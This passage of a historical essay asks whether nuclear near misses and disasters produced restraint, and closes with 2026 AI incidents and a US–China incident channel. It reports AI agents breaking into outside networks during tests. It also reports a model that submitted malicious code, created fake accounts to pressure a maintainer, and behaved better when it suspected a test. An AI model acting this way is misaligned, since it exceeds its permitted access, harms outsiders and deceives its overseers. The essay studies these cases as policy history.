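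If humiliation in Cuba drove the Soviet build-up, the crisis helped produce SALT by making the Soviets determined to catch up, and they agreed to limits once they had. That has little to do with learning restraint. Allison gives a more direct explanation, in which leaders after Kennedy accepted limits on themselves in exchange for limits on their rival. He is right that the agreements worked this way, but leaders did not need to remember Cuba to see the advantage of that bargain. By the late 1960s both governments also wanted to limit the cost of the competition.

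SALT I's limits on offensive weapons were loose. They did not cover bombers or the number of warheads on each missile. The Soviets deployed their first missile with separately aimed warheads in 1974, and by 1979 they had almost 500 such missiles carrying more than 3,000 warheads. The total number of Soviet missiles had barely changed since the agreement, but the missiles could hit far more targets.

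This expansion frightened Americans, who came to believe that a Soviet surprise attack could soon destroy about 90 per cent of America's land-based missiles. Podvig shows that they overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles. A warhead has to land very close to a hardened silo to destroy the missile inside. American intelligence estimated that half of the improved Soviet warheads would land within 220 to 280 metres of their targets, while Soviet planners put the distance at 350 to 400 metres. On Podvig's figures, the Soviet Union could barely have carried out such an attack in 1991, about a decade later than American intelligence had reported.

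According to Podvig, Soviet leaders had been trying to make their missiles able to survive an attack. So even ten years after the Cuban crisis, with a treaty in force, each side read the other's precautions as preparations for a first strike. The United States responded with a large build-up of its own in the 1980s.

### Public concern after the test ban

The public had pushed governments towards the test ban, but much of that pressure disappeared after the signing. In *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), the historian Paul Boyer examined American attitudes to nuclear weapons between 1963 and 1980. He found that the intense concern of the late 1950s and early 1960s faded quickly after the treaty, even though the arsenals kept growing. He thought the treaty had encouraged an illusion that the danger was passing. The Vietnam War also drew activists away, and people could not see underground tests.

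Kimball and Boese similarly argue that the treaty ended the most visible part of the arms race and so reduced the pressure on governments to ban all tests. Governments did not complete a treaty banning all tests until 1996.

But the test ban cannot have relieved all the fear, because polls show that much of the fear of war had gone by April 1963, four months before the signing. The treaty had a clearer effect on the fear of fallout, since it dealt with most of what worried parents about strontium-90 in milk. This was a gain for public health, but it left the weapons in place and removed the reason many people had for thinking about them, so campaigners for wider disarmament lost support.

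This complicates the cheerful account in Responsible Statecraft's *What ever happened to our fear of Armageddon?*, which treats the test ban as the start of a long run of successes. The article rightly notes that several treaties followed and that citizens helped bring them about. But it says the world dramatically cut its nuclear arsenals over the next 25 years or so, when they were near their peak for most of the 1980s. Mass protest against nuclear weapons returned that decade, after a long gap.

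### The state of arms control in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its main limits while the two governments worked out a replacement, but President Donald Trump rejected the offer, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, called instead for a new era of arms control that would include China.

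For a short time it seemed that an informal arrangement might replace the treaty. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast recorded that week, mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Six months later the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that the two countries were not discussing limits. In late September Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin spokesman, said that talks should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp (2026) in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*.

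Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen on 19 November. They declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association was unimpressed because the same three countries, with Britain and France, had made a stronger statement in 2022. The five had also held regular talks on nuclear matters since 2010 without concrete results. As of December 2026, no negotiations on limits had begun.

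China is an obstacle to a three-way treaty. Its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones, so equal cuts make little sense to Beijing. Blinova (2026), in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Xi proposed eventually eliminating nuclear weapons, while Trump said giving them up was "very hard". The Soviet Union was in a similar position in the 1960s and would not negotiate limits until it had caught up with the United States.

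The restraint on testing has lasted better. No country is publicly known to have exploded a nuclear device since North Korea did in September 2017. The 1996 treaty banning all tests has still not come into force, although 179 countries have ratified it, as Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reported in September. The largest nuclear powers have voluntarily refrained from testing since the 1990s.

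That moratorium is now in doubt. In autumn 2025 Trump ordered his officials to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) noted in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that nobody was sure whether he meant explosions or only missile test flights, and that his government's later statements did not settle it. Moscow has called American preparations a direct threat to the moratorium and has promised to respond to any test, according to the Russian state broadcaster Vesti.

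China has also been accused of cheating by secretly conducting muffled underground nuclear tests. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, describes an American experiment with ordinary explosives that was meant to help detect such tests. Albert Latter had described this way of hiding a test before the missile crisis, and suspicion about it still makes a complete ban harder to agree on.

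### After the leaders who were afraid

Kennedy died in November 1963 and Khrushchev lost power eleven months later, so other people made nearly all the decisions that followed. Khrushchev's successors, Brezhnev and Kosygin, had both been in the Soviet leadership during the crisis. They avoided new ultimatums over Berlin, but they also ordered the largest missile build-up in Soviet history. A frightened leader may well want more weapons for protection, and Shevchenko's story suggests that Soviet officials remembered the humiliation at least as well as the danger.

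The deepest arms cuts came from leaders who had played no part in the crisis. In 1987 President Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to eliminate all their intermediate-range land-based missiles. Neither man had held national office in 1962, so their willingness to disarm did not come from managing the missile crisis.

Restraint lasted longest where governments had put it in a treaty that did not need renewal. The 1963 test ban has no end date, so it stayed in force through changes of leadership and the collapse of the Soviet Union. Breaking it would also bring back fallout, which other countries would detect within days. New START was due to expire in 2026, so its limits would continue only if leaders still wanted them. The ABM Treaty had no end date, but the United States withdrew in 2002 to build missile defences, which suggests that such a treaty lasts only while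 no major party sees a large advantage in leaving.

When Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen, none of them had governed through a crisis like Cuba's. In October 1962 Trump was sixteen, Putin had just turned ten and Xi was nine. They endorsed Reagan's sentence about nuclear war, which they could do without accepting any limit on their own weapons.

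## Whether other near misses and real disasters produced restraint

Most other nuclear scares changed little beyond the equipment or procedure that had failed, which suggests that near misses do not generally produce restraint. Real disasters have had mixed results, although many people assume that governments act once they can see the damage. Governments acted within months of Chernobyl, but the attempt to control nuclear weapons after Hiroshima failed.

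### The American false alarms of 1979–80

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missiles and bombers, showed a large Soviet attack. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (Burr, 2012) reports that software that simulated an attack for testing had somehow got into the live warning display. Ten fighters took off, and so did the airborne command post from which a president would direct a nuclear war, without President Jimmy Carter on board. Satellites and radars showed no launches, and officers concluded that the alarm was false.

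It is unclear how frightened anyone was. NORAD officers later told a senator that they had thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false. But the National Security Archive has since reported that eight minutes after the missiles appeared, NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway". In a well-known story, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was a minute away from phoning the president when he heard it was a mistake. Notes by his military assistant cast doubt on this account, and Brzezinski may have mixed up two alarms.

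Newspapers reported the false warning within days. Official sources reassured reporters that it had not been urgent enough to tell top officials. This worried the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, most, and he wrote secretly to Carter on 14 November that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

Brezhnev wrote privately to the American president about the danger of war, as Khrushchev had in 1962. The Pentagon and Brzezinski took charge of the reply, which called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under reliable control. A fairly junior official delivered it three weeks later. Marshal Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet policy, found the reply's wording insulting. He wrote that false alerts were not rare and that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me".

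The Americans also had a political reason to play down the danger. NATO was debating whether to accept new American nuclear missiles in Europe, and Washington did not want Moscow to use the incident to cast doubt on American control of them.

NORAD's computers produced three more false alarms in May and June 1980. Investigators blamed the June ones on a 46-cent chip. Routine messages reported that "000" missiles were on their way, and the faulty computer replaced some of the zeros with twos. Bomber crews started their engines. Afterwards NORAD got a separate computer for testing. It had requested one before the first alarm, but officials had refused to pay for it. New procedures also required NORAD's commander to determine that the country was under attack before forces did more than take precautions.

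Carter's secretary of defense, Harold Brown, warned him that another malfunction might cause a further alarm, but said that "human safeguards" left no chance of an irreversible mistake. Brown treated the alarms as a resilient near miss, proof that the system had worked. The political scientist Scott Sagan objects that the same alarm might have ended differently if it had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

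The alarms led to better equipment and procedures but no new agreement. A 1971 agreement already required the two governments to notify each other if their warning systems detected something that might start a war, and their angry exchange did not change it. Relations got much worse when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979.

### Petrov's alarm

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles in flight. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, decided the alarm was false. He expected a real attack to involve far more missiles, did not fully trust the new system, and had no confirmation from ground radar. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered the alarm.

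Many people credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, points out that the General Staff in Moscow immediately accepted his judgement, which suggests that his superiors were not expecting an attack. This makes the alarm seem less dangerous, but safety still depended on an officer who distrusted his equipment.

The alarm could not have frightened both rivals into an agreement, because the Americans did not know about it. Petrov said his superiors praised him, then reprimanded him for not filling in the duty log. They moved him to a less sensitive post. He believed rewarding him would have meant punishing the people responsible for the faulty system. The story became public only after the Soviet Union had ceased to exist. According to the US National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*, nobody outside the Soviet military knew it until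 the late 1990s, though Miles cites a Russian military journal that described the alarm in 1993.

### Able Archer and Reagan

In early November 1983 NATO rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner two months earlier, and American missiles were about to arrive in West Germany. In a 1990 review quoted by the State Department's historians, an intelligence advisory board found the Soviet reaction unusually strong. The Soviets flew more than 36 intelligence missions, suspended other flights for a week, and moved nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would deliver them. The board thought Soviet military leaders might have feared that the exercise was cover for a real attack.

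Miles thinks the Soviets did not expect the exercise to disguise an attack. The Politburo, the Soviet leadership's top committee, discussed only domestic business when it met on 15 November. Mikhail Gorbachev, who was already a member, said the matter never reached him. Soviet officers listened to NATO's communications and believed they would recognise a real order to release weapons. Miles also says the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise moved to the use of nuclear weapons, which would have been a strange time to relax if anyone expected an attack. The board thought the alert lasted until about 11 November, when the exercise ended.

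The National Security Archive (2018) published evidence on the other side. In one speech, Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that their main objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. Members of the Politburo also warned about NATO exercises. These documents show that senior Soviet officials worried about a surprise attack, but they could have worried for years without believing that this particular exercise was one.

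President Ronald Reagan's reaction is more relevant to the question of restraint. On 18 November 1983 he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the Americans ought to tell them nobody intended to attack. Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021) argues that the near miss did some good, because Reagan took Soviet fears seriously while senior CIA officials dismissed them as propaganda. Jones's *The 1983 War Scare* (2013) adds that Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, remembered discussing the Soviet reaction with Reagan several times that November. In June 1984 Reagan wrote that "maybe they are scared of us" and that he wanted to explore this face to face with the new Soviet leader.

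But McFarlane was speaking 26 years later. The State Department's historians found almost no documents that would have told Reagan about the Soviet alert at the time, and they write that what prompted his diary entry "remains unclear". The Heritage Foundation's *"1983" and "The Brink" Review* says that on the day he wrote the entry, officials briefed him on Soviet fears of a first strike.

Reagan had other reasons to think about nuclear war that autumn. According to The Week's *The Soviet War Scare of 1983*, he received his first briefing on the American war plans at about the same time and learned that even a "winnable" war would kill at least 60 million people. He also watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on a Kansas town, and wrote that it left him "greatly depressed".

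Reagan's case does not fit Cohen's fear theory, because he never expected destruction within hours. He seems to have learned that the other side was afraid, which a leader can conclude from a false report as well as a true one. If Miles is right that Soviet leaders had not felt this scare, Reagan still drew a useful conclusion from it.

The results came slowly. Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on intermediate-range missiles on 23 November 1983, when the American missiles began to arrive, and the two countries did not sign a treaty on such missiles until December 1987. The Americans also removed every mention of Able Archer from the intelligence estimate they gave their NATO allies, whose forces had taken part in the exercise.

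### India and Pakistan from Kargil to May 2025

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. In February 1999 their prime ministers met in Lahore, and their officials signed an agreement to warn each other of missile tests and reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war. Within months the two countries were fighting near Kargil, in disputed Kashmir, after Pakistan sent troops across the line dividing the region.

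Cohen finds no sign that Kargil made Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's army chief, afraid of nuclear war. He dates Musharraf's fear to the end of May 2002. The Indian and Pakistani armies had been mobilised since militants attacked India's parliament in December 2001, and after another attack India's prime minister threatened to invade. Musharraf, by then president, tested missiles and threatened a nuclear response, but "hardly slept" as he waited to see what India would do.

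Musharraf then became more cautious. The two governments agreed to a ceasefire in Kashmir in 2003 and held secret talks that may have come close to a settlement. In 2005 they turned the Lahore promise about missile tests into a formal agreement. Deaths in Kashmir, which had passed 4,500 in 2001, fell for years.

American pressure on Musharraf to stop supporting militants after the attacks of 11 September 2001 could also explain his restraint. Cohen replies that Musharraf mostly resisted that pressure, handing no militants over to India and later releasing many of those he had arrested. But this also weakens Cohen's case, because a leader terrified of another crisis might have kept them locked up. Cohen also measures fear partly by how much Pakistani newspapers wrote about the crisis, which is weak evidence of what Musharraf felt.

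Any lesson Musharraf learned did not last long after he left office. He resigned in August 2008, and that November gunmen from Pakistan killed more than 160 people in Mumbai. BASIC, a British research group, argues in *Restraint at Risk* that each crisis since 2019 has set a new and more dangerous threshold for military action. In May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, India and Pakistan fought for four days with aircraft, missiles and drones. Pervaiz writes in *One Year After Pahalgam* that they struck deep across the international border for the first time since both became openly nuclear-armed.

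Fear of nuclear war probably helped to stop the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026) explains that each side trusts the other not to force it to choose between humiliating defeat and nuclear war, because both fear such a war. Kennedy warned against forcing an adversary into that choice in his American University speech. BASIC also credits outside mediators and the stories that let both governments save face.

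But a government that trusts the fighting to stop in time may be more willing to start it. Dawn's *How South Asian military calculus has changed after May 2025* (2026) reports that both sides now think they can escalate with conventional weapons without reaching the nuclear threshold. Shortly after the fighting, Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced a "new normal" in which India would not tolerate "nuclear blackmail". This is the closest real-world parallel to the confidence that Dillon and Tinsley found in their experiments.

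The Indian and Pakistani governments may have learned something true about how much force the other will accept, but the Belfer Center's *Escalation Gone Meta* warns that a future conflict would leave little margin for error. Analysts cited in Dawn's *Next India-Pakistan conflict may be ‘more dangerous’, analysts warn* (2026) expect outside powers to have fewer chances to contain the next one.

India and Pakistan have shown little new restraint since. In The Straits Times' *India-Pakistan ties* (2026), Nirupama Rao, a former Indian foreign secretary, calls relations colder than at almost any point since 1947. A modest exception came in June 2026, when serving officials from both countries joined unofficial talks in Colombo on crisis communication, as Yousaf (2026) reports in *Pakistan, India hold Colombo dialogue*.

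### Hiroshima and the Baruch Plan

Visible harm was not enough to produce arms control after the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. The two bombs killed more than 100,000 people by the end of the year, and news of them spread around the world within days.

The United States made a serious proposal for international control of atomic energy in 1946. In March, a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal recommended an authority that would control uranium and run all dangerous nuclear plants. In June, the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations. He added punishments for violators that no country could veto. The United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed that the United States destroy its bombs first and that governments discuss controls afterwards.

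A United Nations commission approved Baruch's plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could not work without Soviet consent, and the talks dragged on without agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

The American and Soviet governments drew different conclusions from Hiroshima. The Americans wanted to stop anyone else from building the bomb, while Joseph Stalin wanted one as soon as possible and set up an emergency programme two weeks after the attack. Baruch's plan would have required him to open his country to inspectors and stop work while the United States still had atomic bombs.

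Hiroshima is an imperfect test of whether disasters produce restraint, because the United States bombed Japan deliberately. An accident that killed Americans or Russians might have affected their governments differently.

The bombings may still have produced restraint of another kind. On 10 August 1945 President Harry Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his permission. Henry Wallace, his secretary of commerce, wrote in his diary that Truman told the cabinet the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. Truman later fought a war in Korea without using the bomb, and no country has used one since. Deterrence explains much of that record, but it cannot explain Truman's order, because nobody could have retaliated in August 1945.

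### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine and spread radioactive material across Europe. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until the evening of 28 April, after instruments in Sweden had detected the radiation.

Governments agreed quickly after the Chernobyl explosion. By 26 September 1986, five months later, they had adopted two conventions at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In one they promised to notify each other of accidents that might send radiation across borders, and in the other to help each other in an emergency. Experts needed only about four weeks that summer to draft both, largely because the agency had already published voluntary guidelines on the same subjects in 1984 and 1985. A broader convention on reactor safety followed in 1994.

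Soviet engineers had warnings about this type of reactor before the Chernobyl explosion. In 1975 an accident damaged part of the core of a similar reactor near Leningrad. In 1983 tests at Ignalina, in Lithuania, showed that lowering the control rods, which should shut the reactor down, could briefly increase its power. The designers knew about this fault but did not fix it, and the operators at Chernobyl did not understand the danger. Engineers changed the rods and the fuel only after the explosion.

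Chernobyl is the clearest case of a disaster producing restraint where near misses had not, since the earlier near misses involved the same reactor design and the same fault. But the Soviet authorities had kept those warnings secret, so it is hard to know whether a publicly known near miss would have been enough.

Chernobyl's effect on nuclear weapons policy is less certain. In a television address on 14 May 1986, Gorbachev, by then the Soviet leader, extended his country's halt to nuclear testing and linked the accident to the danger of nuclear war. Twenty years later he wrote that the accident had made the effects of a nuclear bomb much easier to imagine, and that experts had told him a single large missile could contain a hundred Chernobyls.

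Gorbachev had already halted nuclear testing in August 1985 and proposed in January 1986 to abolish all nuclear weapons by 2000, so the Chernobyl accident in April 1986 probably strengthened views he already held. Khrushchev had refused on-site inspections, but the accident embarrassed the defenders of Soviet secrecy, which may have made it easier for Gorbachev to accept inspections in the 1987 missile treaty.

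### The cases compared

The table includes the missile crisis for comparison and separates the main India–Pakistan crises, because they had different results.

| Event | Who knew, and how soon | Were both rivals frightened? | Was a proposal ready? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962 | Both leaders and the public, within days | Yes | Yes, for a hotline and a test ban | Both agreements within a year |
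| US false alarms, 1979–80 | US officers at once, Moscow and the public within days | No, mainly Moscow | Nothing beyond the 1971 agreement | Better computers and procedures |
| Petrov's alarm, 1983 | Soviet officers at once, the public in the 1990s | No | No | A technical correction |
| Able Archer, 1983 | US intelligence, mostly over the next few months | Disputed | Missile talks were under way, but Moscow left them | Perhaps a more conciliatory Reagan |
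| Kargil, 1999 | Both governments and the public, within weeks | Little sign of it | Yes, the Lahore measures | Another crisis in 2001 |
| India–Pakistan crisis, 2001–02 | Both governments and the public, at once | Musharraf was, India is less clear | Yes, the Lahore measures | Ceasefire, secret talks, a missile-test agreement |
| India–Pakistan conflict, May 2025 | Both governments and the public, at once | Probably enough to stop fighting | Older measures only | Colder relations |
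| Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 1945 | Everyone, within days | Moscow mainly feared being without the bomb | Yes, by 1946 | No agreement, an arms race, no further use |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Moscow at once, other countries within days | Both were worried about accidents | Yes, the IAEA guidelines | Two conventions in five months |

The disasters did not always lead to more restraint than the near misses. The missile crisis led to an arms control treaty within a year, while Hiroshima did not. The successful proposals of 1963 and 1986 also required less of governments than the Baruch Plan had.

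### Whether the fear of 1962 was borrowed from 1945

The missile crisis may not be a pure example of a near miss producing restraint, because Kennedy and Khrushchev knew what had happened to Hiroshima. If they could picture nuclear war only because one country had already used the bomb on cities, their fear came from a real disaster. A near miss involving a danger that had never killed anyone might then frighten people much less.

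There is some support for the idea that the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki encouraged later restraint. By 1962 people had seen photographs of the ruined cities and read survivors' accounts, most famously in John Hersey's *Hiroshima* (1946). Military planners also learned some of what they knew about burns and radiation from studies of the survivors.

The best reply is that hydrogen bomb tests and war plans gave leaders a more relevant picture of nuclear war than Hiroshima did. The Hiroshima bomb destroyed one city, and Japan surrendered and recovered. A war in 1962 could have destroyed whole countries, and nobody could have learned that from Hiroshima alone. Castle Bravo in 1954 had shown how far dangerous fallout could spread, and Soviet physicists warned Khrushchev that year about the effects of the new weapons. As Kennedy left a 1961 briefing on the likely results of a nuclear war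 with the Soviet Union, he reportedly said to Dean Rusk, "And we call ourselves the human race."

Stalin's behaviour suggests that the memory of Hiroshima was not enough to make leaders careful. He blockaded West Berlin in 1948 and approved North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950, when the bombing was recent and only the Americans had a large stock of nuclear weapons. If the memory had been enough, we would expect him to have been more careful than Khrushchev.

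Kennedy and Khrushchev also drew on their memories of conventional war, as Khrushchev's letter of 26 October shows. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, like Dobbs, traces Kennedy's caution partly to the Second World War. To that extent, their fear came from an earlier disaster, though one much larger than Hiroshima.

Cohen would reject the argument for another reason. In his theory, only a leader's own crisis teaches restraint. Khrushchev's Berlin ultimatums support this theory, since he could already picture the harm a nuclear war would do when he issued them. But he might have been less frightened in October 1962 if he couldn't have pictured it, so Hiroshima could have contributed to his fear without being the main cause.

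The strong version of the borrowed-fear argument is probably wrong. Leaders needed evidence of what the weapons could do that was hard to dispute, but tests could provide it without anyone attacking a city, as a fifteen-megaton explosion did.

### When near misses have changed policy

These conditions come from a handful of cases, and historians are least likely to know about secret near misses that changed nothing.

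- People with the power to change policy learned of the danger soon enough to act. This is well supported. Petrov's alarm could not affect relations between the two governments because only one of them knew about it.
- A proposal was ready. This is well supported. Negotiators had already discussed a hotline and a limited test ban before October 1962, and India and Pakistan had agreed on the Lahore measures before 2002.
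- Neither side had to accept a serious disadvantage. This is well supported, mainly by contrast with the Baruch Plan, which was detailed and ready but would have left Stalin unarmed while the Americans still had bombs.
- Both rivals were frightened. This is poorly supported, because only the missile crisis clearly meets the condition. Moscow removed its tactical warheads from Cuba when the Americans did not even know they were there, and Reagan may have changed his mind without being afraid of an attack himself.
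- Leaders believed that luck had helped to save them. This is poorly supported by history, although it fits the experiments. American officials in 1980 trusted their safeguards and made only technical changes, but the bad state of relations with Moscow could explain that just as well.
- Leaders felt that they still had some control. This is poorly supported. It fits Kennedy, Khrushchev and Musharraf, but historians have to infer what they felt largely from what they did.

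## AI near misses in 2026 and how governments responded

In spring 2026 American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had made with a chatbot. That summer, AI agents being tested broke into the computer networks of outside organisations. In September the United States and China agreed to create a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The break-ins probably contributed more to this agreement than the near-boarding did. Neither government appears to have explained publicly how the channel will work.

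### The Chinese ship

CNN revealed the ship incident on 18 September, citing four people familiar with it. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the ship was in the Middle East during the American war with Iran. An analyst in Special Operations Command, which oversees the US military's commando forces, questioned a chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public sources with classified intercepts and concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

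Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship. Military aircraft were already in the air. Officials then examined the intelligence more closely, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not answer its questions. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that Central Command, which oversees American forces in the Middle East, did not immediately comment either.

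Four sources are reasonable evidence that the incident happened, but the claim that it was extremely dangerous depends on just one of them, who said it "almost started a war". Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, writes that it could have led to human extinction. That would have required China to respond to the boarding with force and the fighting to escalate into nuclear war. A boarding party would probably have discovered the mistake when it searched the cargo, so an angry diplomatic dispute seems more likely. Still, an armed boarding might have killed people, and Beijing might not have believed that a chatbot was to blame.

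The report's familiar format apparently made the chatbot's answer look like ordinary intelligence. Officers at NORAD had a similar problem with the simulated attack of 1979, and in both cases people found the error by checking other evidence. In the ship incident, they found it only after aircraft had taken off. Someone who trusts the system could still call the incident a resilient near miss because human checking worked. However, CNN reported that the military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI output. Organisations also use different systems and safety procedures, so the next mistake might reach people who check less carefully.

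The Pentagon does not appear to have announced any change in response to the incident. It had been expanding its use of AI since January, when the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, published a strategy for an "AI-first" military. In August, some months after the aborted boarding, the head of Special Operations Command, Admiral Frank Bradley, said that AI was speeding up intelligence work and making once-impossible missions possible. Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026) reports that he also warned about malign actors using AI to deceive people, which is a different problem from an American analyst trusting a chatbot. He may not have known about the ship, or may not have been free to discuss it.

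Biddle complains that the ship got little attention while politicians and the press were preoccupied with rogue AI. This was probably partly due to the secrecy. By the time the public heard about the ship, the danger had been over for months, and there were no pictures or named witnesses. The Chinese government may not have known either until CNN published its story.

### AI agents in outside networks

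An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, often using other software and the internet. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents had unexpectedly broken into other companies' networks during internal tests.

In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI tools, while trying to complete a task that OpenAI's engineers had set. The hack was public by 23 July, when Politico reported that it was raising alarm in Washington. On 9 September Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident of its own, involving an early version of its Claude model.

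In June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a service that reports statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), OpenAI said this happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise, and that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed records on individual patients. The New York Times reported the breach on 23 September, about three months later.

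In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. During the test, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said in its October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, that no harm resulted.

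The institute then replayed the scenario. The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real person unconnected to the test, even though it often described such an attack as harmful when asked separately. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also more often described the situation as a test. Their better behaviour may therefore partly reflect suspicion of a test, in which case it might not carry over to real work. Anthropic's assessment called the July conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

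These incidents differ somewhat from the ship's near miss because the agents did get into real networks, so the small harm happened and only a larger one was avoided. The same behaviour would have been much more serious if an agent had damaged a hospital's systems or entered a foreign military network, where officers might have taken it for an attack by the agent's home country.

People also disagree about who or what was at fault. Biddle compares the break-ins to a missile test in which humans launch the missile and it then veers off course, though he says many observers took them as a sign that AI would soon have bad intentions. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face attack. If careless testing is the only problem, companies can fix it with better isolation and governments can hold them liable. Stronger limits make more sense if developers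 cannot reliably control the models. The replay of the July incident partly supports the second explanation, because the attacks continued after the researchers told the model about the real target.

### Proposed laws and international appeals

Members of the US House of Representatives responded to the break-ins within weeks, unveiling a bill in July that would require an emergency "kill switch" for AI systems. Politico's headline linked the bill to the OpenAI hack, which makes this one of the clearest cases of a 2026 incident prompting a political proposal, although introducing a bill takes much less political support than passing one.

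In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Sanders's office announced it as a ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause in advanced AI, though Biddle describes it as a halt to all AI development. According to a November article in Reason, the bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections, so his proposal may get further than the first bill, but President Donald Trump could veto it.

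The incidents were only one source of alarm that September. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger publicly agreed and put the chance at more than 10 per cent within ten years. Biddle and The Straits Times both describe an uproar afterwards. The Sanders–Casar bill appeared in the same month, so it is hard to say how much of its support came from the break-ins and how much from the researchers' warnings.

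Other governments have mostly made statements. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits. The United States and China did not sign. Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year, according to Al Jazeera.

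Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development and says a slowdown would help China catch up, as Sedensky (2026) reports in *Bessent*. When Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His administration also opposes international rules. In *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, Stan (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as saying that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The administration could accept an incident channel because it does not limit what American companies can build.

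### How the incident channel came about

The American and Chinese governments had discussed AI risks before any of these incidents. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The two governments did not set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents at either meeting.

Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 16 September that the Americans were open to discussing shared AI risks at talks with China that weekend. The talks took place in New York on 20 September, two days after CNN's story about the ship. Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides kept American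 chip export controls out of the discussion.

The two sides described the result differently. 信報財經新聞's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, a report from Hong Kong, says Bessent told CNBC that the two governments had agreed on a formal dialogue, including an emergency hotline. He said they wanted a shared understanding of the main risks, including runaway agents and non-state groups. Chinese state media said only that the two men had discussed AI-related issues. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry confirmed on 24 September that the countries had held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultations.

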